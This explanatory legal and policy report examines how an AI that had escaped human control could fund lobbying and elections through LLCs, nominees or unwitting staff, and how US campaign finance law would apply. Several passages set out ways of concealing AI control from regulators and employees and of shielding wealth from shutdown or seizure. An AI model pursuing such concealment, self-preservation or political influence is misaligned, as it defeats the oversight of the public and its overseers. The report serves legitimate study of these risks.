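# Corporate lobbying and political spending by AI-controlled companies

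## How could wealth held by an AI reach politics through a company?

Corporate political activity is the use of company money to influence elections, laws and government decisions. In the United States, companies pay lobbyists, join trade associations, fund election advertising, and give to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Owners, directors and executives usually decide where this money goes. A few computer scientists and law professors have asked what would happen if an AI system made those decisions instead and no person could overrule it. They have in mind an AI that has escaped human control and has its own money. Such an AI could use political influence to keep the government from taking its money or shutting it down.

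An AI-controlled company is a legal entity in which an AI system makes the decisions, including how to spend money, and no human directs that system, regardless of who is in charge on paper. A retailer whose software buys advertising overnight does not meet this definition, because its managers can change the software's instructions or turn it off. Nor do OpenAI, Anthropic and the other AI developers, which people own and run. Legal scholars use the similar term "algorithmic entity". *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) applies it only where an algorithm makes the entity's decisions "without human participation". A person may have written the algorithm but must no longer be able to modify it.

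The law treats software as property, so an AI would need a company to own a building or bind anyone to a contract. LoPucki gives the example of a program that encrypts people's data and demands a ransom in bitcoin. The program might commit the crime and collect the payment without any legal identity, but it could not then lease an office, open a bank account, sue a supplier or order goods for delivery. A fake human identity would get around some of these obstacles, but creating one takes fraud, which may be discovered at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company can change the employees or agents who represent it without arousing suspicion.

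### Who would appear to be in charge

A company controlled by an AI could look quite different from outside depending on the people involved. It might have no human members, a nominee who is listed as owner or manager but does not make the decisions, or ordinary staff who believe they work for a human owner.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, invented the company with no human member and first described it in 2014. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US business form whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how an LLC runs. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) explains the method. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular software system determines, transfers the system's hardware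 and intellectual property to the LLC, and withdraws. This leaves a zero-member LLC whose operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's outputs. The software can be simple. Bayern suggests an escrow agent or a broker of cloud computing, perhaps with a lawyer on retainer so that the company does not lose lawsuits by failing to answer them.

LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to hide their nature. LoPucki argued that a company lets an algorithm do business with people as any other firm would, and makes it harder to regulate by concealing it from regulators. An entity that disclosed its nature would risk losing both benefits. If governments required every company to name its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, an algorithmic entity would have to admit that it had none or lie. LoPucki believed in 2018 that probably no US state required this.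 LoPucki had no actual algorithmic entity to observe and argued from incentives.

Lawyers disagree about whether Bayern's arrangement would be legally valid. Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that the law already allowed it. Matthew Scherer, a persistent critic of the method, replies that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left, and LoPucki also calls Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable. Bayern's fallback is for the founder to create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each company then has a member, so the rules on memberless companies don't apply. LoPucki accepts that this version works.

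LoPucki also ran a small test of a related point by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose charter replaced the board of directors with management by an LLC. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. The test did not establish how a court would rule if the arrangement were challenged, and a human, LoPucki, filed the paperwork.

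Bayern thinks one permissive state would be enough, because under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that charters a company governs its internal organisation even when the company does business elsewhere. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) also asks whether a zero-member LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only by unanimous vote.

A nominee director avoids this legal puzzle. Firms in offshore centres sell the services of directors who agree to follow instructions, and LoPucki reports that the most successful have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Their contracts typically provide that an "authorized person" will send the instructions, and the client can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Directors almost everywhere have a legal duty to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but according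 to a good deal of scholarship that LoPucki cites, nominees obey whoever appointed them. An AI could send its instructions by email. The arrangement's weakness is that the nominee knows somebody else is in charge. Investigators of corporate crime say that front men usually confess when the police confront them, though a nominee who had only ever received emails could tell the police little.

In *Unethical Research* (2016), independent researcher Federico Pistono and University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagine an AI that copies the workings of a normal business, hires people, and divides up the work so that no employee needs to know "who or what is controlling the whole". Employees couldn't reveal the AI's control because they wouldn't know about it. They would still need to believe that someone owned the company, and LoPucki's warning about fake human identities applies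 to that owner. An invented person can never visit the office and is always at risk of discovery. Layers of holding companies would ease the problem, since employees of a subsidiary often don't know who ultimately owns it.

Bayern and LoPucki disagree about whether removing the humans changes much. Bayern thinks it does not, because an AI with one willing collaborator can already do through that person nearly everything that a memberless company would allow. LoPucki answers that the collaborator is a restraint. A government can threaten a person with prison, friends and relatives can apply pressure, and there are things even an unscrupulous person will refuse to do. An AI could also copy itself into a new company, which takes an hour to form in some jurisdictions and costs as little as $70 in some, whereas human accomplices take time to find and may be unreliable. Bayern's argument is a reason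 to look first at political spending through nominees and unsuspecting staff, since neither arrangement depends on how a court reads an LLC statute. If LoPucki is right, the spending may be harder to stop when there is no person to punish or pressure.

### The route from money to policy

Suppose that an AI earns money by selling an online service. An LLC holds the money in a bank account and signs contracts. The LLC hires a lobbying firm, whose staff meet legislators to oppose a bill that would require every company to prove that a human controls it. The bill fails in committee, and the LLC keeps its money and can pay for the next campaign. Wealth thus reaches politics through a legal entity, which pays an intermediary to influence officials or voters, and the resulting policy protects the wealth. Any of these steps can fail, because a bank may refuse the account, a lobbyist may insist on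 meeting the client's owner, a legislator may take the meeting but vote for the bill, and a later legislature may reverse the policy.

Four channels connect the company to officials and voters:

- **Lobbying** is paid contact with officials, and the work behind it, meant to affect laws, rules or government decisions.
- **Trade associations** are membership bodies, usually tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, that lobby and speak for an industry. A member's money then supports arguments that carry the industry's name.
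- **Election spending** by companies can go through super PACs. These political committees may raise unlimited sums to urge votes for or against candidates, as long as they do not coordinate with any candidate or party, and they must report their donors.
- **Undisclosed nonprofit spending** runs through groups such as 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisations, which may do some election work and usually need not name their donors publicly. The common name for political spending whose original source the public cannot see is dark money.

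A company can use several of these channels at once, and the AI industry already does. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by an advocacy group that favours tighter campaign finance rules, counts over $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic and individuals such as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen. People decided to make these donations, so the figure is evidence of how much money the channels can carry, but not of whether an AI could gain access to them.

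### Where the idea comes from

Computer security researchers publish methods of attack so that others can build defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote their 2016 paper to do the same for an AI that somebody had made malevolent on purpose. In a short passage on legislation, they argue that such an AI would lobby its way to control of Congress and other lawmaking bodies, because lobbying would take far less time and energy than the alternatives. They expect the AI to prefer lobbying to force because armies are hard to hide. Favourable laws would increase its influence, which would bring more favourable laws.

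The paper's only evidence for the political step is a claim from Lawrence Lessig's *Republic, Lost* (2011) that 0.05 per cent of the US population can consistently pass laws against the will of the majority. The paper concludes from this that an AI would lobby. Even if Lessig's figure is right, it concerns a small group of people with established connections, and a newcomer with money but no voters or allies might do much worse. The paper gives no budget for the lobbying and no price for a law. It also assumes that the AI could predict which behaviour would attract attention and that companies could dominate the market within a decade.

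In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies have a right to spend money to influence elections. LoPucki infers from this that if profitable algorithmic entities exist by the time legislators debate limits on AI, they would probably have a right to take part in that debate, and could do so anonymously through layers of companies. Bayern's method concerns the capacity to make contracts, own property and sue, and the 2019 essay sets constitutional rights aside as a separate matter. The extension to political rights is therefore LoPucki's own, and a court would have to agree that those rights survive when no human controls the company.

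LoPucki also calls algorithmic entities "inevitable" because they can react faster than human-run businesses, lose no knowledge when staff leave, and cannot be meaningfully punished. These would be advantages for an entity that already existed, but they do not show that anyone will set one up and give up control of it. LoPucki lists possible motives for doing so, including terrorism, curiosity and escape from liability, but gives no example of anyone acting on them. The claim that such entities could support themselves is based on machine victories at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, and on the opinion of commentators.

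In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) builds on LoPucki's article and focuses on wealth. Yampolskiy argues that *Citizens United* makes it possible "to convert financial wealth to political power", and that politicians backed by AI-controlled companies could help install figureheads on the Supreme Court and expand the rights of AI systems. Yampolskiy wrongly describes the ruling as allowing companies to make unrestricted donations to politicians. The Court removed limits on companies' independent political spending, but companies still may not donate directly to federal candidates.

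The wealth in Yampolskiy's argument comes partly from monopoly and partly from long-term investment. A company that lasts indefinitely could leave its investments alone for centuries. Yampolskiy calculates that at the returns of the past hundred years, $1 million would grow to $1.6 trillion in 150 years, which implies a return of 10 per cent a year. Yampolskiy acknowledges that this ignores inflation. If prices rose 3 per cent a year, the $1.6 trillion would buy what about $19 billion buys today. The calculation also assumes that no tax, lawsuit or crash reduces the fund in that time, and that the company spends none of it on politics along the way, since money spent would stop compounding. Neither Yampolskiy nor LoPucki measures what a given sum would buy in politics.

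### Has an AI ever paid for politics?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent or an AI-controlled company making a political payment on its own initiative or hiring a lobbyist. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company that hid its controller well would leave ordinary-looking records. Some cases do come close in one respect or another.

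The example closest to an actual payment is a $50 campaign donation. *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT* (Hodges, 2025) describes asking OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, to donate to the Ohio politician Sherrod Brown. Hodges provided the money and chose the candidate and the amount. The agent found Brown's website, selected the $50 button and went through the credit card steps until it reached a form asking for more information about the donor. It then returned control to Hodges, who completed the donation. Hodges suspected that the agent would have completed the payment alone if it had a saved login and stored card details, but did not test this.

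A super PAC from September 2026 sounds much closer to AI control. Griffiths (2026), in *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC*, reports that StarkFreedom, a New Hampshire group, will rely on AI for its research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. It plans to spend up to $2.5 million promoting third-party candidates in close Senate races, hoping they will draw more votes than the margin between the two main parties and cost Republicans the seats. Griffiths counts four races, while *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC and Plans to Spend $2,500,000* (Ballot Access News, 2026) lists six candidates in six states.

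The headline overstates the AI's role. Aaron Day, a political activist, founded the group and says he wants to punish the Republican Party. In 2016 he won nearly 18,000 votes as a third-party Senate candidate in a race that the Republican lost by 1,017. Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026), relaying a report by Semafor, also describes Day as directing the money. Still, StarkFreedom suggests that AI can do much of a political committee's staff work, which would matter to an AI trying to limit the number of human witnesses.

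In *The AI candidate running for the White House*, Muir describes several weeks of emails from an AI agent that introduced itself as Claude and announced that it was running for president. The agent had a website and a list of policies. The episode involved publicity, but Muir mentions no spending.

Other projects have focused on forming companies rather than on politics. In May 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio and obtained a tax identification number. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said that nobody had directly instructed the agent to do so. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* attributes the claim that this was a first to Justice Conder, the project's developer. This account comes from ClawBank itself, and even if the agent did act unprompted,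 its developer may still be able to switch it off. Manfred has also operated publicly, posting online that it does "not need permission to exist". LoPucki's expectation of concealment fits this case poorly, although a business selling a product has reasons to advertise that a hidden AI would not have.

Commercial services that form companies for AI agents can keep a person at the top of the ownership chain. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* advertises an LLC, a bank account and a corporate card for an agent in about fifteen minutes. Meow verifies the identity of a named beneficial owner before it opens the account. The operator's parent company then owns all of the agent's LLC and collects its revenue.

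## What may a company spend on US politics, and does it matter who controls it?

A company organised in the United States may spend unlimited amounts on its own advertisements for or against a federal candidate and on donations to a super PAC, but it may not give anything to the candidate or to a national party. Congress wrote some of these rules in the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), and federal courts created the rest by striking down parts of it. Most of the rules depend on what kind of entity pays and who receives the money. Only the rules on foreigners depend on who decides to spend it, and they might not apply to an AI.

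### Contributions and independent spending

Congress strengthened FECA in 1974 after learning how large donations could influence policy. Justice Elena Kagan recounts one example in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*). President Nixon's administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk. Nixon reversed the decision after meeting industry leaders, and told aides that the dairymen must first reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign. Congress responded by capping what one donor could give a candidate ($1,000 per election then, $3,500 now) and what people could spend on elections independently.

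In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress limit contributions but struck down limits on independent expenditures. A contribution is money or anything else of value that someone gives to a candidate, party or political committee. The Court allowed limits on contributions because an official might trade a favour for a large one. An independent expenditure pays for a message that urges a vote for or against a candidate, without coordination with any candidate or party. The Court rejected limits on these because reaching the public costs money, so a cap reduces how many issues a speaker can discuss and how many people will hear. If an outside spender plans an advertisement with the campaign, the law counts the cost as a contribution, since paying a candidate's bills is as useful as giving the candidate cash.

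Companies face a stricter rule on contributions than individuals do. The U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations* prohibits "any corporation whatever" from contributing in a federal election, and an officer or director who consents to the contribution also breaks the law. A company may set up a political action committee (PAC) to contribute instead, but the PAC's money must come from voluntary donations, mostly from shareholders, salaried managers and their families. An AI-controlled company with ordinary employees could therefore run a PAC, but a zero-member LLC without staff would have no one to ask for donations.

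The statute does not mention LLCs. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, classifies them by their tax status. An LLC that has chosen to pay tax as a corporation falls under the corporate ban. The FEC treats most others as partnerships, which may contribute within limits, and attributes each contribution to both the LLC and its members. A zero-member LLC that had not chosen corporate taxation would have no member to whom the FEC could attribute a contribution.

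Federal law also barred companies from independent spending until *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The case concerned a 2002 law that stopped corporations and unions from using their general funds to urge a vote for or against a candidate, or to pay for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The Court held that companies have the same right as people to spend independently. The ban on corporate expenditures is still in the statute, but the FEC can no longer enforce it.

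Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt an official, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently. That ruling led to super PACs. PACs of all kinds raised more than $15.7 billion in the 2023–24 election cycle, while the parties raised $2.7 billion, according to FEC figures that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in 2026.

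### What changed in June 2026

FECA also limited how much a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. A national party could spend up to $130,600 with a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate in the largest state. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down these limits 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC*, overruling a 2001 decision that had upheld them.

The ruling changes little for companies in federal elections. According to *NRSC v. FEC*, a memo from the law firm Skadden (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026), national parties still may not accept corporate contributions and super PACs still may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The majority said in a footnote that it was not deciding anything about outside groups, but Kagan warned that anyone who had followed the Court's recent decisions "might reasonably beware". If the Court also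 struck down the limits on outside groups, a company might be able to pay a candidate's bills directly.

Companies may have more room to spend in state elections. Hong and colleagues note that state rules can be looser for gifts to parties than for gifts to candidates, and that states that limit coordinated party spending must now consider whether they can still enforce those limits. If a state let companies give unlimited sums to parties but nothing to candidates, a company could give a large sum to the state party, which could then pay for a candidate's advertisements, rent and polling.

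The ruling also makes rich individuals more useful to candidates. Kagan calculates that one donor can give $551,300 to a joint fundraising committee, which divides it among a candidate ($7,000 across the primary and general elections), the national party ($44,300) and fifty state parties ($10,000 each). State parties often pass their shares on to the national party within days, and the national party can now spend all of it on that candidate. The majority answered that disclosure and the rules against earmarking party donations for a candidate would prevent abuse. Kagan did not think disclosure would uncover backdoor dealings, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). An AI and its company are both barred from making such a donation, and a human nominee may make one only with the nominee's own money.

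Under the majority's reasoning, Congress may limit political money only to prevent donors from exchanging it for official acts, or appearing to. Congress may not limit spending because big spenders gain influence or access, or to equalize speakers' influence in a campaign. An AI could gain a great deal of influence by buying a thousand television advertisements and asking candidates for nothing in return. If the Court applied this reasoning to AI-controlled companies, Congress could not restrict their independent spending merely because they had become powerful.

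### Is an AI a foreign national?

Suppose an AI controls a Delaware LLC with a US address and a US bank account. Foreign nationals may not give or spend money, directly or indirectly, in any federal, state or local election. The U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* defines the term to include any individual who is not a US citizen, US national or lawful permanent resident, and any "foreign principal", a category Congress borrowed from the law on foreign agents.

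The LLC is probably not foreign. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Agents and Propaganda* chapter defines foreign principals to include foreign governments, foreign political parties, and organisations that are formed under foreign law or have their principal place of business abroad. A Delaware LLC is formed under US law, so only its place of business could make it foreign. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts may hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court held that a corporation's principal place of business is where its officers direct and control it. That test would be hard to apply to a company that has no officers and is controlled by software running on servers in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. A human manager with an office in Delaware would make the company look clearly American.

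Whether an AI is itself a foreign national depends on the word "individual", which FECA does not define. No AI holds citizenship or permanent residence, so an AI that counted as an individual would be a foreign national, even if Americans had built it and it ran in Texas. The U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* (2016) lists an individual as one kind of "person", alongside partnerships, corporations and "any other organization or group of persons". The nearest guide is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, and that an AI therefore cannot be an inventor. A court that read FECA the same way would find that an AI is not a foreign national.

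That reading leads to an odd result under an FEC rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals* bars a foreign national from directing, controlling or even indirectly taking part in a company's decisions about election spending. Of the federal rules described here, it comes closest to regulating who controls a company's political money. A Canadian manager on a work visa would break the rule by helping to choose a super PAC for the company, but an AI could make the whole decision without breaking it, because the rule applies only to foreign nationals.

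The rule could still apply to some AI-controlled companies because of the people they hire. If an AI that recruits staff online asked a worker in Manila to recommend a super PAC, the worker's advice could count as taking part in the decision. The rule is harder to apply to a foreign developer. If the developer were still giving the AI instructions, the company would not be AI-controlled. But if the developer had trained the AI years earlier to favour certain policies, a court would have to decide whether that training counts as indirect participation.

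Anyone who received the LLC's money would have little reason to investigate. A committee that accepts a foreign contribution breaks the rule if it knows the money is foreign or overlooks facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask whether it is. The FEC's examples of such facts are a foreign passport, a foreign address, a foreign bank and residence abroad. None of these would appear in a payment from the Delaware LLC.

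An AI might also escape the law by sending cryptocurrency straight to a campaign, without using a company. Under FECA, a contribution is something that a "person" gives to influence a federal election, and an AI is neither an individual nor an organisation, so its payment might not count. Judges could avoid that conclusion because Congress wrote that "person" *includes* the items on its list, which leaves room for others. Prosecutors could also attribute the payment to whoever owned the software. Using an LLC removes most of the doubt, since even a zero-member LLC is probably an organisation and therefore subject to the limits and bans.

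### Federal contractors and straw donors

A company that sells goods or services to the federal government may not contribute to candidates, parties or political committees. Under the U.S. Code's *Contributions by Government contractors*, the ban lasts from the start of negotiations until the work ends or the negotiations fail. FEC guidance applies it to LLCs and to their election expenditures, but not to state or local elections. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* stresses that *Citizens United* did not end the ban, and super PACs may not take contractors' money. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the ban on contractors' contributions in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2018).

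The penalties can be small. Akin Gump's *Before Contributing to a Super PAC* describes how Marathon Petroleum Company gave $500,000 to each of two super PACs before the 2020 election. At the time, Marathon had one federal contract, a jet fuel contract worth just over $1 million, and the staff who approved the donations did not know about it. The FEC fined the company $85,000, or 8.5 per cent of what it had given.

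This ban applies to an AI-controlled LLC as it does to any other company. A company can easily avoid it by selling only to consumers and other businesses. An AI could also win government contracts through one company and spend on politics through another. The second company would need its own income, because the ban also covers a contractor's indirect contributions.

A straw donor gives someone else's money in their own name. Federal law forbids this, and also forbids knowingly letting one's name be used for such a contribution or knowingly accepting one. An AI-controlled LLC that earns money online and gives it to a super PAC under its own name is not a straw donor. The money legally belongs to the LLC, even if the AI decides where it goes, because an AI cannot own property.

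The straw-donor ban would matter if the AI tried to give money to candidates directly. To get around the ban on corporate contributions, the LLC might pay its nominee a "bonus" on the understanding that the nominee would donate it to a senator's campaign. The LLC would be breaking the law, and so would the nominee if they knew what the money was for. The ban could also apply if the AI donated through a newly formed company to hide which business had earned the money.

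Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent. The FEC warns in its guidance on foreign money that people who break the rules "knowingly and willfully" may face criminal charges. Courts usually treat what employees and agents know as the company's knowledge, but unsuspecting staff would have no knowledge of the violation. No court appears to have decided whether information held only by an AI system counts as the knowledge of the company it controls. The FEC could still seek a civil fine from the LLC, but there might be no person to punish, as LoPucki feared.

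### Does a company without humans have a right to speak?

None of these statutes stops an AI-controlled Delaware LLC with no government contracts from spending unlimited amounts on elections. Whether Congress could ban this spending depends on why companies have speech rights. The *Citizens United* majority relied partly on the rights of the people who make up a company and partly on the public's interest in hearing its message. For a company without people, the first argument would allow a ban and the second would not.

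Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the government may not punish "citizens, or associations of citizens" for political speech. He saw a corporation as an association that had "taken on the corporate form". A zero-member LLC is not an association of citizens, because it has no members. Bayern's two LLCs that own each other are not one either, because each company's only owner is the other. A company with a nominee owner includes one citizen, who has no say in what it does. A company with unsuspecting staff includes many citizens, but they joined to earn a salary, and none of them decided what the company would say.

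The argument about the public goes back to *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), in which the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from most spending on referendums. The justices reasoned that speech can inform voters whether it comes from a company or a person. An accurate advertisement about a senator's voting record would be just as informative if an AI had paid for it. The 2026 majority similarly wrote that "[m]ore speech is generally better than less speech". On this view, it should not matter whether a company has any members.

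In *Citizens United as Bad Corporate Law*, Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor, and Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, reject the idea that a corporation is an association of citizens. They argue that people form a corporation to create a legal entity separate from themselves, which is why shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts and why the company can make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Shareholders do not associate with one another and have no political views in common, and many Americans own shares only through retirement or college savings funds. Macey and Strine conclude that a company has only the rights that statutes give it, and that Congress may treat it differently from a person. Montana and Hawaii have tried to use companies' dependence on state law to keep them out of elections.

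Macey and Strine's description of the corporation fits a zero-member LLC better than it fits most corporations, because such an LLC is only a legal entity. One of their main objections is that *Citizens United* lets managers spend investors' money on politics without their consent, while the Court protects workers from having to pay for a union's political speech. That objection doesn't apply to a company with no investors. The larger difficulty with their argument is that lower courts must follow *Citizens United*, and the majority in *NRSC v. FEC* showed no interest in retreating from it.

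In *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising a longer article, University of Denver law professor Michael Siebecker argues against speech rights for AI-controlled companies in particular. He imagines a gun maker called Fun Guns that hires consultants to reverse a fall in sales. The consultants' AI, Ethel, predicts that racism, distrust of the media and fear of government will sell more guns, so it creates fake people on social media to spread all three. Siebecker concludes that if AI determines what companies say in politics, giving them the same speech rights as humans is incompatible with "human sovereignty", and that courts should at least curtail those rights.

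The example does not quite support the conclusion. Fun Guns hired the consultants and could presumably fire them, so Ethel is a tool of a company that people run. The harm comes from deceiving voters with fake people, and it would be much the same if a human advertising agency did it. CLS Blue Sky Blog also states that AI entities can already own and operate businesses without effective human oversight. That claim depends on legal arrangements such as Bayern's, whose validity other lawyers dispute.

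The best reply to these critics is that voters have their own rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices did not have to decide whether the foreign publishers had any rights, because the rights of American readers were enough. A ban based on AI control would also require officials to investigate how a company made its decisions. Many companies now use AI to draft messages and choose audiences, so an official could threaten a corporate critic with an inquiry into whether humans were really in charge. Disclosure would let voters know that an AI had paid for an advertisement and judge it accordingly, and the 2026 majority described disclosure as often less restrictive than a ban on speech.

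This reply is incomplete, because federal law already keeps some paid messages from voters. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a three-judge federal court upheld the ban on election spending by foreign nationals. It held that a country may exclude foreign citizens from the process by which it governs itself, and the Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2012 without an opinion. The ban applies even if Americans might learn something from a foreigner's advertisement. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the *Bluman* opinion as an appeals court judge and later, as a justice, wrote *NRSC v. FEC*, which treats preventing corruption as the only permissible reason for limits. The two opinions are easiest to reconcile if the corruption rule protects only speakers who belong to the political community.

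*Bluman* gives Congress its most promising model for a law against election spending by AI-controlled companies. An AI cannot vote, hold office or become a citizen, so Congress could argue that it is as much an outsider as a foreign government. This argument would be strongest against a zero-member LLC. A company with human members could answer that its members are citizens and that the money is legally the company's, even if the members leave every decision to software. Congress would then have to show that control matters more than ownership, which is already the premise of the FEC's rule on foreigners taking part in spending decisions.

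No court appears to have ruled on whether a company without humans has First Amendment rights, and the question could stay open for years. Someone would have to challenge a new restriction, and an AI-controlled company that sued in its own name would draw attention to its controller. A super PAC that wanted the company's money could sue instead, arguing that the restriction interfered with the PAC's right to receive donations and the public's right to hear its advertisements.

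## How does lobbying work, and how much policy does it buy?

An AI-controlled LLC could hire a lobbyist without first winning a free speech case. Federal law sets no limit on what a company may pay lobbyists, as long as they register and report the work. The fees buy expert help and often access to officials. It is harder to establish how often lobbying changes policy, because companies choose when to lobby and usually face opponents who lobby too. Estimates of the return on lobbying spending run from about 130 per cent in a study of energy legislation to 22,000 per cent in a study of a single tax break.

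### What a lobbying budget pays for

Lobbyists mainly give politicians and their staff information in private, as *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), a review of the academic research, explains. The client's money pays for this work and does not go to the politician. A senator deciding how to vote wants to know how each choice will affect their chances of re-election or higher office and the policies they believe in. A lobbyist might therefore give the senator an estimate of how many jobs a bill would eliminate in their state.

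A company can employ its own lobbyists or hire contract lobbyists, who work for a law or lobbying firm and serve several clients at once. Contract lobbyists suit a company new to lobbying because they bring contacts, and many of them used to work in Congress or at an agency. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, one of the top firms, represents Nvidia, Palantir and Toast, according to Bloomberg Government. In-house lobbyists know the business better and are less likely to reveal its plans. De Figueiredo and Richter note that companies may avoid outside lobbyists when corporate secrets are at risk. For an AI-controlled company, those secrets would include the fact that an AI controls it.

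Both kinds of lobbyist spend much of their time arranging and attending meetings. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company's main lobbying topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

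Lobbyists also draft bills, amendments and briefing notes, which busy legislative staff may use with few changes. One clause can matter more to a client than whether the whole bill passes. Meta tried to add a provision to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the tech industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics.

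Agencies make much policy without Congress. An agency must usually publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and respond to the significant ones before it adopts the rule. Anyone may comment without hiring a lobbyist. A company's lawyers can submit cost estimates and alternative wording, and can later sue if the agency ignored an important objection.

Technical bodies that few voters have heard of make other decisions. A consulting firm run by Richard Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, represents the Data Center Coalition in the process that lets companies help shape the rules of a large regional electricity market. Tanglis and O'Grady point out in *Generative Influence* (2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that lobbying data does not include such work.

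De Figueiredo and Richter find broad agreement that lobbyists concentrate on powerful legislators, on allies and on members who could go either way. Lobbyists seldom spend time on firm opponents. One theory of why they lobby allies is that lobbying works as a subsidy for legislators who already want the same outcome but lack the staff to pursue it. The lobbyist provides research, drafts and help in persuading colleagues. An AI-controlled LLC that opposed a bill requiring proof of human control would look for committee members who already disliked new business regulation and offer them this kind of help.

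### Why a new company would join a trade association

Most companies do not lobby under their own names. De Figueiredo and Richter report that only about 10 per cent of publicly traded firms do, and that a firm that lobbied one year has a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next. Smaller firms may be unable to afford the fixed costs of lobbying, or may have business before Congress only occasionally. A trade association spreads those costs among its members.

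Trade association dues typically pay for a share of the association's lobbyists and early warning of new bills. Some associations offer larger contributors a seat on the board or on a committee that works out the group's position. A committee member can propose wording that the association later sends to Congress in the name of the whole industry.

An official who receives a letter from an unknown Delaware LLC learns only that one company dislikes a bill. If the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the same argument, the official hears it from an organisation whose members employ voters in every state and whose lobbyists have visited the office many times. The Chamber had 91 lobbyists working at least partly on AI in 2025, the most of any organisation in Tanglis and O'Grady's count, followed by Microsoft with 63. A new LLC could not quickly build a comparable network, but it might be able to join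 an existing one.

Even a new association can get meetings from the day it opens if its leaders are well known. For example, technology, energy and investment companies announced the AI Infrastructure Coalition in November 2025, with Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil among its members. Its co-chairs are Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who was a Democrat and later an independent, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman.

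An association takes positions that most of its members can accept, so it might not oppose a bill requiring human control. Companies run by people would have little to fear from such a bill, and some might support it to get rid of an automated competitor. The LLC would do better to object to paperwork for small firms, because other members could share that objection. Its dues would usually not appear in public lobbying reports, which list what the association spends but not what each member paid.

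### Studies that find large returns

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying concerns the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which gave companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, used audited tax disclosures to compare the savings with the cost of lobbying for the provision. They found a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent, or 22,000 per cent. According to a newspaper report reprinted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 large multinationals had spent $283 million and saved over $62 billion.

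The figure describes one campaign that succeeded. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because it is usually impossible to measure what a company gained directly from lobbying. The calculation also attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, although Congress might have passed it anyway. Companies that had not lobbied could use the holiday too, so any one company that lobbied might have saved nearly as much by letting the others pay for it. Without the holiday, some of the profits would have stayed abroad, where the 35 per cent rate did not yet apply, so the companies saved less than the gap between the two rates implies.

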